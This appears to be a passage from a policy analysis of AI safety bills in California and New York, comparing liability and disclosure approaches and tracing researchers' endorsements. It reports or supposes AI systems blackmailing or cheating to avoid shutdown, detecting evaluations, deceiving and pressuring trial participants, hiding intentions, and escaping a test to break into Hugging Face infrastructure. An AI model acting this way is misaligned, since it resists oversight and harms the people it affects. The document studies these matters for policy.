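Hinton and Lessig both backed the amended bill after it passed, despite the cuts made in August. In September, Hinton joined a statement by around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. The signers considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. A week earlier, Lessig and other academics had called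 the bill a "solid step forward" but said it did not address every risk.

### SB 813 and its letter

The next joint letter supported SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that treated liability very differently. It proposed voluntary certification for developers in exchange for liability protection, which would make certified developers harder to sue. The non-profit group Fathom (2025), which co-sponsored the bill, published the letter on 17 April 2025. The 21 signers included all four people who wrote the August 2024 letter.

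The signers described a system in which the Attorney General would accredit private bodies called multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs), made up of independent experts, civil society leaders and industry leaders. Each MRO would write safety standards for known and foreseeable risks, publish them and update them as the technology changed. A developer could choose to have an MRO assess it against those standards in return for "certain legal protections under state law". Developers that chose not to take part would face no new duties.

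The signers did not specify the protections in their letter, although the scheme's value to victims depends on them. Suppose the developer in the $2 billion attack on the power grid was certified, and the owners of the damaged substations sued it for negligence. If certification were a complete defence, they would lose even if they could prove the developer had been careless in a way the MRO had missed. If certification only created a presumption of reasonable care, they could still win with enough evidence to rebut it. "Certain legal protections" could mean either, so a signature on the letter does not show how much liability a signer was willing to give up.

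In August 2024 the four had written that the public could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, but in April 2025 they recommended a system that was "entirely voluntary". Two differences make this less of a reversal than it sounds. Under SB 813, an outside body would have checked the companies that joined, whereas nobody had checked companies on their earlier promises. The scheme also depended on liability to attract companies, since protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer that does not expect to lose any. But a reckless developer could have stayed out, and the state would have had no new power over it.

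The signers called SB 813 "the most responsive, well-designed model yet", but added that many of them thought more had to be done and that they might disagree about what. They had few bills to choose from in California that April. SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill, and the legislature was not considering any successor to the liability rules in SB 1047.

The other 17 signers came from several fields:

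- **AI and computing:** Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research; Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs; Alex Pentland of Stanford; Andrew Hickl of the Allen Institute; and Adam Russell of the University of Southern California.
- **Law, philosophy, business and social science:** Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and the University of Toronto; Peter Railton of Michigan; David Danks of the University of California, San Diego; Ajay Agrawal of Toronto; Kartik Hosanagar of Pennsylvania's Wharton School; Jacob Shapiro of Princeton; and S. Craig Watkins of the University of Texas at Austin.
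- **Policy and advocacy groups:** Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who is also at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies; Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation; and Kay Firth-Butterfield of Good Tech Advisory.

Newsom signed a later version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It calls the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and has the Government Operations Agency approve them instead of the Attorney General. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. The 21 people who signed the April 2025 letter were supporting the earlier proposal, so their signatures don't show what they thought of these changes.

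### Statements for SB 53

On 9 July 2025, Wiener announced the transparency rules in SB 53. The same day, Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, published statements from Hinton, Bengio and other supporters. Hinton said that AI's risks "could threaten us all" and that greater transparency about how companies address safety concerns "is an important step towards addressing those risks". He did not compare transparency with liability or mention SB 1047.

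Bengio said even less about disclosure in his statement. He pointed to recent evidence that frontier systems can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down or to achieve other goals. By advancing SB 53, he said, California could keep supporting cutting-edge AI while "taking a step towards addressing these severe and potentially irreversible harms". His reason for acting on AI risk would have supported SB 1047, or a stricter bill than either, just as well.

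Other supporters did explain why they wanted disclosure. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, called transparency essential for systems that people rely on for critical decisions. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, cited the California working group's report as a sign of growing consensus on transparency. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argued that people who disagreed about much of AI policy could still agree on reporting rules and whistleblower protections, because these would deter the worst practices "without interfering with innovation". Hinton and Bengio's statements appeared in the same press release, but that does not show that they shared these reasons.

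Hinton and Bengio had also used similar language for much stronger measures. In 2024, Bengio and his co-signers called SB 1047 an "important and reasonable first step", and in 2025 Hinton called transparency rules an "important step". People who want a bill to pass tend to describe it this way, however strong it is. The phrase implies that the speaker expects more to follow, but it is weak evidence of how good a substitute they thought the new bill was for SB 1047.

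Fathom published these 2025 endorsements of SB 813, and Encode AI published those of SB 53, each while campaigning for the bill. Sponsors often ask for such statements and print a few sentences of support. The statements are good evidence that Hinton and Bengio wanted SB 53 to pass, but weak evidence of how they ranked it against a liability-style bill, because a group publishing a press release for SB 53 had little reason to ask them.

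### Support for RAISE

Hinton and Bengio also supported RAISE. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that backed the bill, listed both as supporters in November, along with Encode AI. Hochul had not yet signed the bill, and the group was still describing the June text. The version the two scientists were listed as supporting therefore banned unreasonably risky releases as well as requiring disclosure.

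Bengio's work also contributed indirectly to the case for RAISE. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, for its warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The report reviews scientific evidence, so his citing it does not mean that the scientists who worked on it took a position on the bill.

Nearly 40 experts reportedly backed RAISE in a joint letter in July 2025. The signers' names are unconfirmed, so it is unclear from the letter whether Russell, Lessig, or anyone who had opposed SB 1047 supported the bill.

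### Russell, Lessig and the opponents of SB 1047

The table covers the four people who wrote the August 2024 letter and two of the best-known academic opponents of SB 1047, Li and Yann LeCun. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

| | 2023 paper on liability | August 2024 letter for SB 1047 | Other positions on SB 1047 | April 2025 letter for SB 813 | SB 53 | RAISE |
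|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Author | Signed | Supported it in Fortune, August 2024 | Signed | Statement of support, July 2025 | Listed supporter, November 2025 |
| Hinton | Author | Signed | Supported it in February and September 2024 | Signed | Statement of support, July 2025 | Listed supporter, November 2025 |
| Russell | Author | Signed | No record found | Signed | No record found | No record found |
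| Lessig | Not an author | Signed | Supported it again around September 2024 | Signed | No record found | No record found |
| Li | Not an author | Did not sign | Opposed | Did not sign | Welcomed it after Newsom signed it | No record found |
| LeCun | Not an author | Did not sign | Opposed | Did not sign | No record found | No record found |

"No record found" does not mean that someone declined to support a bill. The two joint letters have complete lists of signers, but SB 53 and RAISE have no such list. Encode AI quoted only a handful of people, and the Tech Oversight Project named only the two most famous scientists. Russell and Lessig may have supported either bill in a letter to a legislator, or nobody may have asked them. There is also no record of either criticising the bills. Claims that "the researchers" moved from liability to disclosure therefore rest on two of the four people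 who signed the August 2024 letter.

It is also unclear how many academics moved in the other direction, from opposing SB 1047 to supporting a milder bill. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that the SB 813 letter showed opponents of SB 1047 starting to accept less far-reaching proposals. The opening of the story, which McNerney's office reposted, identified none of them. Li and LeCun did not sign the letter, nor did three other prominent opponents of SB 1047: the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Ion Stoica, and the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard. Decoded may have been referring to less prominent critics among the 21.

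Some opponents of SB 1047 still opposed RAISE. The AI Alliance, a coalition of open-source developers, academics and non-profit groups, wrote to New York's legislative leaders two days before the bill passed, arguing that it would undermine the state's position as a centre of AI innovation (AI Alliance, 2025). The June text still included the ban on risky releases, so it is unclear from the letter whether the coalition would have opposed a bill limited to disclosure.

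Li is the clearest case of an academic who opposed SB 1047 and later spoke in favour of one of the new laws. But she welcomed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, which is a weaker endorsement than one given while the vote was still uncertain, and she was partly welcoming the adoption of her own working group's recommendations. Still, by autumn 2025 Li, Hinton and Bengio had all spoken in favour of SB 53, a year after taking opposite sides on SB 1047.

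## The view that researchers came to prefer disclosure first

Li, Hinton and Bengio may have agreed on SB 53 because experts had come to see disclosure as the better first rule. On this view, SB 1047 would have made courts enforce a standard of care before anyone had worked out what careful AI development looks like. The argument has four steps:

1. Regulators lack agreed standards for testing a frontier model or for deciding how much risk is acceptable.
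2. Without such standards, courts cannot reliably judge whether a developer took reasonable care.
3. If developers have to publish their safety practices and report incidents, regulators and researchers get the evidence they need to write standards.
4. Legislators can then pass stronger rules, including liability, with a better idea of what to require.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the California working group led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, presented much of this case. It took no position on any bill and did not go as far as the claim about courts. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, did make that claim. According to the law professor Weil (2025), who replied to him in *The Case for AI Liability*, Frazier held that norms for AI were still too new for the country to rely on existing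 injury law. But Frazier was defending a federal moratorium on state AI rules, so the same premise can also be used to argue for having no state AI law at all.

### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues built their recommendations around the phrase "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should draw on their knowledge, but outsiders should be able to check their claims. Outsiders could see little at the time. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about their models' risks, 31% for how they reduced those risks, and 15% for what happened once people were using the models.

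The group wanted more public information about training data, safety and security practices, and tests before release. If outside evaluators had tested a model, it wanted the public to know how much time they had, whether the developer paid them, and whether the developer could restrict what they published. It also argued that independent researchers needed legal protection, because many companies' terms of service let the companies ban or sue people who probe a model's safeguards. It raised the possibility of extending whistleblower protections to contractors and to people who report that a company has broken its own safety policy, even if the company has broken no law. Reporting harmful incidents would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable incidents would start short, so that officials were not overwhelmed, and grow as they learned from the reports.

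SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because legislators removed the audits. Bommasani and colleagues had called transparency "often insufficient" without such checks, and had discussed the danger of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. Anyone persuaded by their report had good reason to prefer the July draft of SB 53, which included audits, to the version Newsom signed.

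### Tobacco, oil and the internet

The group based much of its case on history. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own studies confirmed it, but the companies paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. Oil companies did something similar with climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that when only a company holds evidence of its product's dangers, the public needs both disclosure and independent checks. They added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

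The tobacco case supports liability at least as well as it supports disclosure. Lawsuits finally made public what the companies knew, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. The first federal tobacco rule, by contrast, was a disclosure rule, which from 1966 required cigarette packs to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and weaker federal rules later overrode tougher state efforts. The group also argued that early policy choices are hard to undo. If so, a weak disclosure law may delay a stronger law rather than lead to it.

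The group's harshest criticism of courts comes from its history of the internet. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of the machines on the network within a day, disabling or slowing them. Prosecutors won a conviction, but the security flaws remained. Bommasani and colleagues called litigation "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process" that takes over when legislators have not written rules. That is a fair description of the Morris case, but because the case was a criminal prosecution of one student, it offers little evidence of what software makers would have done if they had expected to pay for the damage their flaws allowed.

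The group cited seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as success stories, but all three involve telling companies what to do, not just what to disclose. From 1968, for example, the federal government required carmakers to install seat belts, which have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year by an official estimate. Together, the cases are a good argument for requiring disclosure, but a weaker one for requiring it first and waiting to add other rules.

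### Whether courts can judge reasonable care

The group had solid evidence that AI safety lacked agreed standards. It described methods for testing models as "nascent and ad hoc", and noted that some models could detect when they were being tested, which might lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. A judge deciding in 2025 whether a company had adequately tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons would have had no accepted standard to apply.

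SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and courts to compare them, so it would have produced some of the evidence that courts would have needed to apply its standard of care. This seriously weakens the argument for requiring disclosure first. A legislature can require disclosure and impose a duty of care in the same law, and courts can develop their idea of reasonable care as companies publish more. Delaying the duty of care does spare companies from early rulings that later evidence might show to be mistaken, but companies face no new penalty for carelessness in the meantime.

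Fear of too many lawsuits is also a weaker reason to wait in this field than in most. Commenting on the working group's draft, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued that excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, such as with extreme risks. SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophes, so it would not have led to many small claims. The institute was not neutral in this debate, since Weil is one of its non-resident fellows.

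Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposed a more radical answer, strict liability, which does not require courts to judge the developer's care at all. A court must decide whether the developer's model caused the harm, but not how many tests a sensible developer would have run. Weil also pointed out that a regulator who writes safety rules must estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong. A jury does so afterwards, when it can see how the model failed and hear from experts on both sides.

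### The case for making developers pay

Weil thinks the central problem of frontier AI is that developers keep the profits from releasing a powerful model while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to charge whoever creates it. A tax works well for climate change because each ton of carbon dioxide does a fairly predictable amount of harm, even though nobody can trace a given flood to a given power station. With AI, by contrast, nobody can say precisely how much risk a developer's decision adds, but if a model causes a disaster, investigators have a reasonable chance of tracing it to the company. Weil therefore prefers to make developers pay through the courts.

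Weil does not think negligence law is enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a big car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI company had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If the standard tests are inadequate, a company that runs them can cause great harm and owe nothing. The law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and Weil wants it to treat frontier AI the same way.

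Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent better precautions, because they have to pay for all the harm they cause. Under a standard of reasonable care, they can stop once they have adopted well-established ones. Critics worry about the effect on innovation. Weil replies that strict liability slows a release only when its expected harm approaches its expected benefit, and that it should be slowed in that case. His reply is strongest if developers capture most of the benefit of their work. If a model would greatly benefit people who never pay for it, strict liability could stop a worthwhile release, a problem Weil would address with subsidies.

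The working group left out a historical case for liability. Early in the twentieth century, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work without requiring workers to prove fault. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with much of the 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so liability cannot explain the whole decline. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the research predates that job.

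Weil's argument supports a considerably stronger rule than SB 1047's, which would not have held a careful developer liable even after a catastrophe. So a person could think SB 1047's standard of care was poor because it was too weak, without preferring disclosure.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Liability works less well for the disasters these bills addressed, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and releasing its new model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, or 5% of the expected damage.

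Now suppose better safeguards would remove the risk for $2 billion. Society would come out $8 billion ahead, but a developer that cared only about its own money would refuse, because it would be spending $2 billion to save $500 million. It would also gain nothing from a cheaper measure that cut the possible damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, since either sum would bankrupt it. Weil made this point about a model that kills a million people, noting that additional deaths make no difference to the finances of a company that is already bankrupt.

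Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Trout collected figures on what past disasters cost. The imaginary developer could pay for one like the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, but it could cover only about 0.3% of the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic is thought to have cost the United States.

Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap. If the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover, an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least 1% of that, or $2 billion. The premium and the developer's own expected loss of $500 million would total at least $2.5 billion, so the $2 billion safeguards would be worth buying as long as the insurer lowered the premium for them. The premium would also be due before any disaster, making it harder to ignore than a small chance of ruin. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous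 capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough capital of its own could not release the model.

But $200 billion is far more than insurers now seem willing to risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for lawsuits over much smaller harms. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that AI companies would own jointly, with a compulsory pool as the fallback. Insurers may be able to price rare disasters. Those covering early nuclear plants put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000.

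Even with insurance, $750 billion of the damage in the example would fall on victims or taxpayers. Weil would make companies pay for the risk of such uninsured damage through punitive damages after smaller accidents, while they still exist and can pay. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so the court adds $20 million in punitive damages for each participant.

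This works only if enough small accidents come before a catastrophe. Weil calculated that punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that sum if 10 occur. With 10 near misses, the developer with $50 billion and no insurance would have to pay $100 billion for each one to account for a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is twice what it could pay. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could do great harm might cause no near misses first.

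Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objected that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and that an award 200 times the ordinary damages, as in the drug trial, might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout added that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary widely, and that companies might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make safer models. Trout proposed that the government instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. Experts would earn more for answers that proved surprisingly common, a technique meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the true answer.

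SB 1047 contained neither compulsory insurance nor this kind of punitive damages. Its best remedy for the limited-assets problem was the injunction, since a court can stop a dangerous release whether or not the company could pay for the damage. The problem is therefore a good reason to act before a catastrophe, but it gives little reason to replace liability with disclosure, because a company that publishes its safety plan still bears only a small part of the risk.

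### Published frameworks as evidence of negligence

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the choice is less stark, because disclosure strengthens existing negligence law. Bommasani and colleagues expected that companies with "suspect safety practices would be most vulnerable to litigation", while those with sound, independently checked practices would face fewer lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper that drew on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, likewise argued that "transparency reduces liability exposure for responsible developers".

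This view has some merit. A single framework can help show that a company broke its own promise, but the frameworks may be more useful together. Negligence claims depend heavily on showing that the defendant skipped an established precaution. If six developers publish frameworks and five describe the same test, a plaintiff injured by the sixth company's model can argue that the test is now standard. Before publication became compulsory, that plaintiff might have had to sue first and hope to obtain the companies' internal documents.

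The same process can protect a company whose precautions are ordinary but inadequate. If none of the six runs the test that would have prevented the disaster, their frameworks become evidence that the test was not normal practice. Weil expects a company to usually escape liability if it does all the standard testing, even if its own engineers knew that users might get around its safeguards. Companies also write their frameworks knowing that plaintiffs may read them. Since SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and precautions, a cautious lawyer might advise promising as little as the law permits.

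After some cybersecurity breaches, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that hired them, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout thinks the remedy is to combine disclosure rules with clearer liability, and called SB 53 a step in the right direction for that reason. Liability gives people a reason to use the evidence that disclosure rules make harder to hide. But even with perfect evidence, a plaintiff in the $1 trillion disaster could not collect that much from a company worth $50 billion.

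### Whether stronger rules follow

Six weeks after the working group reported, Li, Cuéllar, Chayes, Bommasani and 16 others set out a wider version of its argument in the journal Science. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more to the public, track harm after release and protect independent researchers. They also recommended defences outside AI companies. For example, governments could tighten controls on suppliers of the materials needed to make a biological weapon, since a person needs those as well as instructions.

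The 20 authors warned that calls for evidence can become an excuse for delay, and cited the tobacco industry as an example. They suggested "if-then" protocols, in which governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether AI will help novices make weapons next year or in 20 years could then agree on what the law should do when it happens. Such protocols would be the best way to keep the promise that stronger rules will follow disclosure. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act includes one, so no test result or incident would automatically impose a duty of care. Supporters of liability would have to win a new vote in the legislature, against companies that will probably be richer by then.

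The period between the two California bills is not encouraging either. Evidence of danger grew after the veto, much of it published by the companies themselves. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Legislators still passed a weaker bill than SB 1047, when the evidence alone should have moved them towards a stronger one.

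In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A California executive order then directed a state agency to recommend changes to SB 53, including a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts. That change would strengthen the disclosure rule, but a duty to prevent the harm is still some way off.

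### Who changed their minds

The view best describes the people involved in the working group. Li opposed SB 1047 in an article that Bengio answered, but a year later she recommended compulsory disclosure and welcomed SB 53. Ion Stoica, who also opposed SB 1047, reviewed the group's draft and co-wrote the 20-author paper in Science. Both had opposed one AI safety law and later publicly favoured a different kind of legal duty.

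Even here, "came to prefer" may be the wrong description. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 proposal with nearly the same title as the *Science* article. Seventeen of the 20 *Science* authors, including Li and Stoica, wrote that proposal. Most of the group seem to have wanted evidence-based rules already in the year of SB 1047. California's 2025 bill was closer to what they wanted, so the bills changed at least as much as the experts' views did.

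Dawn Song comes closer to linking the two camps. In the 2023 paper, Song and co-authors asked governments to make companies legally liable for foreseeable harm. Song then advised the working group and signed the Science article. But the article did not reject liability, and a person can consistently want both liability and disclosure. Song's part in all three is therefore clearer evidence of a move to a different subject than of a change in Song's views.

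The working group's report lists Bengio and Lessig as reviewers of the March draft, but reviewing the draft did not imply support for its conclusions. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, also reviewed it, and six days after the final version came out he co-wrote an attack on the report. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) complained that the report contained no substantive discussion of liability and feared that legislators would take this as a sign that Newsom would veto another liability bill. Their complaint about the omission was reasonable. The group discussed lawsuits mainly as a cost that good disclosure could reduce, mentioned insurance once in passing, and proposed no liability rule.

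In the same article, Stein and Harris supported the early, whistleblower version of SB 53, a milder bill, but said they wished that year's AI bills went further. Weil has not changed position either, and a February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026) was announced as a case for liability as the "central pillar of AI governance".

None of the four professors who signed the August 2024 letter said in the letters, articles and endorsements described so far that they had changed their mind about liability. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Bengio as saying that "we need more transparency in managing AI risks", but SB 1047 had required transparency too. In 2025 Bengio also called for compulsory liability insurance, which suggests that he had not given up on liability. One of the four may still have announced a change of mind in an interview or a talk.

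Some people who publicly argued for transparency in 2025 openly treated it as second best. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called transparency the only workable check on AI companies "in the absence of binding regulation", and described it as much lighter than actual regulation. People who argued this way may have backed disclosure because they thought it was what they could get, rather than because they had concluded it should come before liability.

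## The view that researchers took what could pass

Bengio, Hinton and the other supporters of SB 1047 may have wanted the same thing in 2025 as in 2024, and backed disclosure only because no governor would sign anything stronger. The history of the bills fits this explanation well. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that included a duty to prevent catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, and Hochul had New York's, RAISE, rewritten to remove the duty.

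### What the governors would sign

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had passed with 48, so any successor would need Newsom's signature. Wiener presented the expanded SB 53 to the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. He told members that "given the veto" he had to make sure the administration would be on board, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, said she would support the new bill that day but urged Wiener to study the governor's message so that Newsom could support it too.

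By a second hearing on 11 September, Wiener had dropped the audits and lowered the maximum penalty. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and outside stakeholders. If Newsom's staff were still negotiating over a disclosure bill, they would be very unlikely to have accepted one that exposed developers to unlimited damages.

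The weak point in this inference is that Newsom's veto message had not mentioned liability, and nobody sent him a liability bill in 2025 that answered the objections he did make. Wiener never tested whether such a bill could pass, though he had good reason to think it would fail.

Hochul intervened more directly, sending RAISE's sponsors a marked-up draft on 9 December 2025 that crossed out their whole bill and replaced it with California's text, almost word for word. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quoted an anonymous source who summed up her message as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors negotiated for ten days. They won some concessions but could not restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

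### Federal attempts to block state laws

The sponsors also had to worry that the federal government would forbid state AI laws. A moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have lasted ten years. Encode AI organised five open letters against it, which together represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate removed the moratorium at the start of July, but the Center for AI Safety reported that by September Senator Ted Cruz had revived the idea in a new proposal. In December, supporters tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence policy bill.

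President Trump then acted alone, using an executive order on 11 December to tell the US Attorney General to sue to overturn existing state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet in underserved areas. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues pointed out in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order.

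These threats explain why the sponsors wanted a law quickly, but they do little to explain why the law was about disclosure. The moratorium would have blocked a state disclosure law as surely as a state liability law. The dates don't fit this explanation well either. Wiener promised "No liability" about a week after the Senate vote, when the federal threat had briefly eased. The executive order came more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53 and two days after Hochul sent her draft, though Trump had announced the order earlier that week.

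The federal fight may still have favoured a mild law. Opponents of state regulation complained most about a "patchwork" of conflicting rules, and two large states with the same rules would weaken that complaint. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores said that California and New York could together create a "de facto national standard", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025). They were arguing for RAISE as it had passed, but Hochul could reasonably have used the same argument for copying California, since New York's rules would then match the ones developers already had to follow.

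Federal law could still override state AI laws. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October.

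### The campaigns against the bills

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted 165 opponents of SB 1047 on the industry side. SB 53 attracted fewer, but at the July hearing the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the trade group TechNet both opposed it unless Wiener amended it. They argued that a company's size was a poor guide to how dangerous its models were, and that detailed safety plans could help attackers. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami objected most strongly to audits, saying that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and pointed out that RAISE, as passed, did not require audits. Wiener had already accepted the committee's amendments, including the audits, at the start of the hearing.

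Both trade associations still opposed SB 53 in September, after Wiener had removed the audits, though the cuts may have helped with individual companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company already did what the bill would require, which suggests that Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI companies should only have to meet federal standards. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Wiener said that other large developers did not support SB 53 but were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047. He thought this unsurprising, because SB 1047 had been "more of a liability bill".

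Opponents of New York's RAISE Act spent money on advertising as well as lobbying. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other state bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Google showed the network's advertisements against RAISE more than six million times. The AI Alliance spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on its own campaign. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, noted that the alliance's members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, and asked several member universities whether they knew about the advertisements, but none answered.

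These sums were small compared with the $100 million that Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, promised to spend on the 2026 elections. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group chose Bores's congressional campaign as its first target and released an attack ad the week Hochul sent her draft. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the group had "scared" the governor.

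No direct evidence supports that guess. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, but Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000. Her office denied that donations affected her decisions. Accounts of what the industry wanted also differ. Dayen cited a Tech:NYC representative who wanted to bring RAISE closer to California's law, while Lapowsky's sources said that the group had preferred some of RAISE's wording and that Hochul cut more than it had asked for.

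In one poll, 84% of New Yorkers backed RAISE, and Wiener put support for SB 1047 at nearly 80% in California, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

### Why the sponsors narrowed their bills

Wiener explained the change most plainly in October 2025, speaking with two law scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He described SB 1047 as a liability law that would have exposed a company if it skipped safety testing and something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he said, "and so" SB 53 was a transparency law. He did not claim that disclosure worked better or that courts were unready to judge AI developers.

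Wiener also said that after the veto he kept the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers and start-ups. He then waited for the California working group's report and added its recommendations. A month before the podcast, while SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Wiener had told Zeff that the governor "laid out a path, and we followed that path". He still needed Newsom's signature then and had reason to flatter him. He had the signature by the time of the podcast, so his blunter account there deserves more weight.

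In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). This implies that he thought audits were left out because of Newsom, not because of any flaw in audits themselves.

The sponsors did not explain every cut this way. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted the whistleblower clauses narrowed, Wiener could not recall the details and his office declined to answer. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed for the change, but he partly defended it on its merits. He argued that if a law protected too many people, some would use it unfairly against their employers, and that companies had a real interest in guarding trade secrets.

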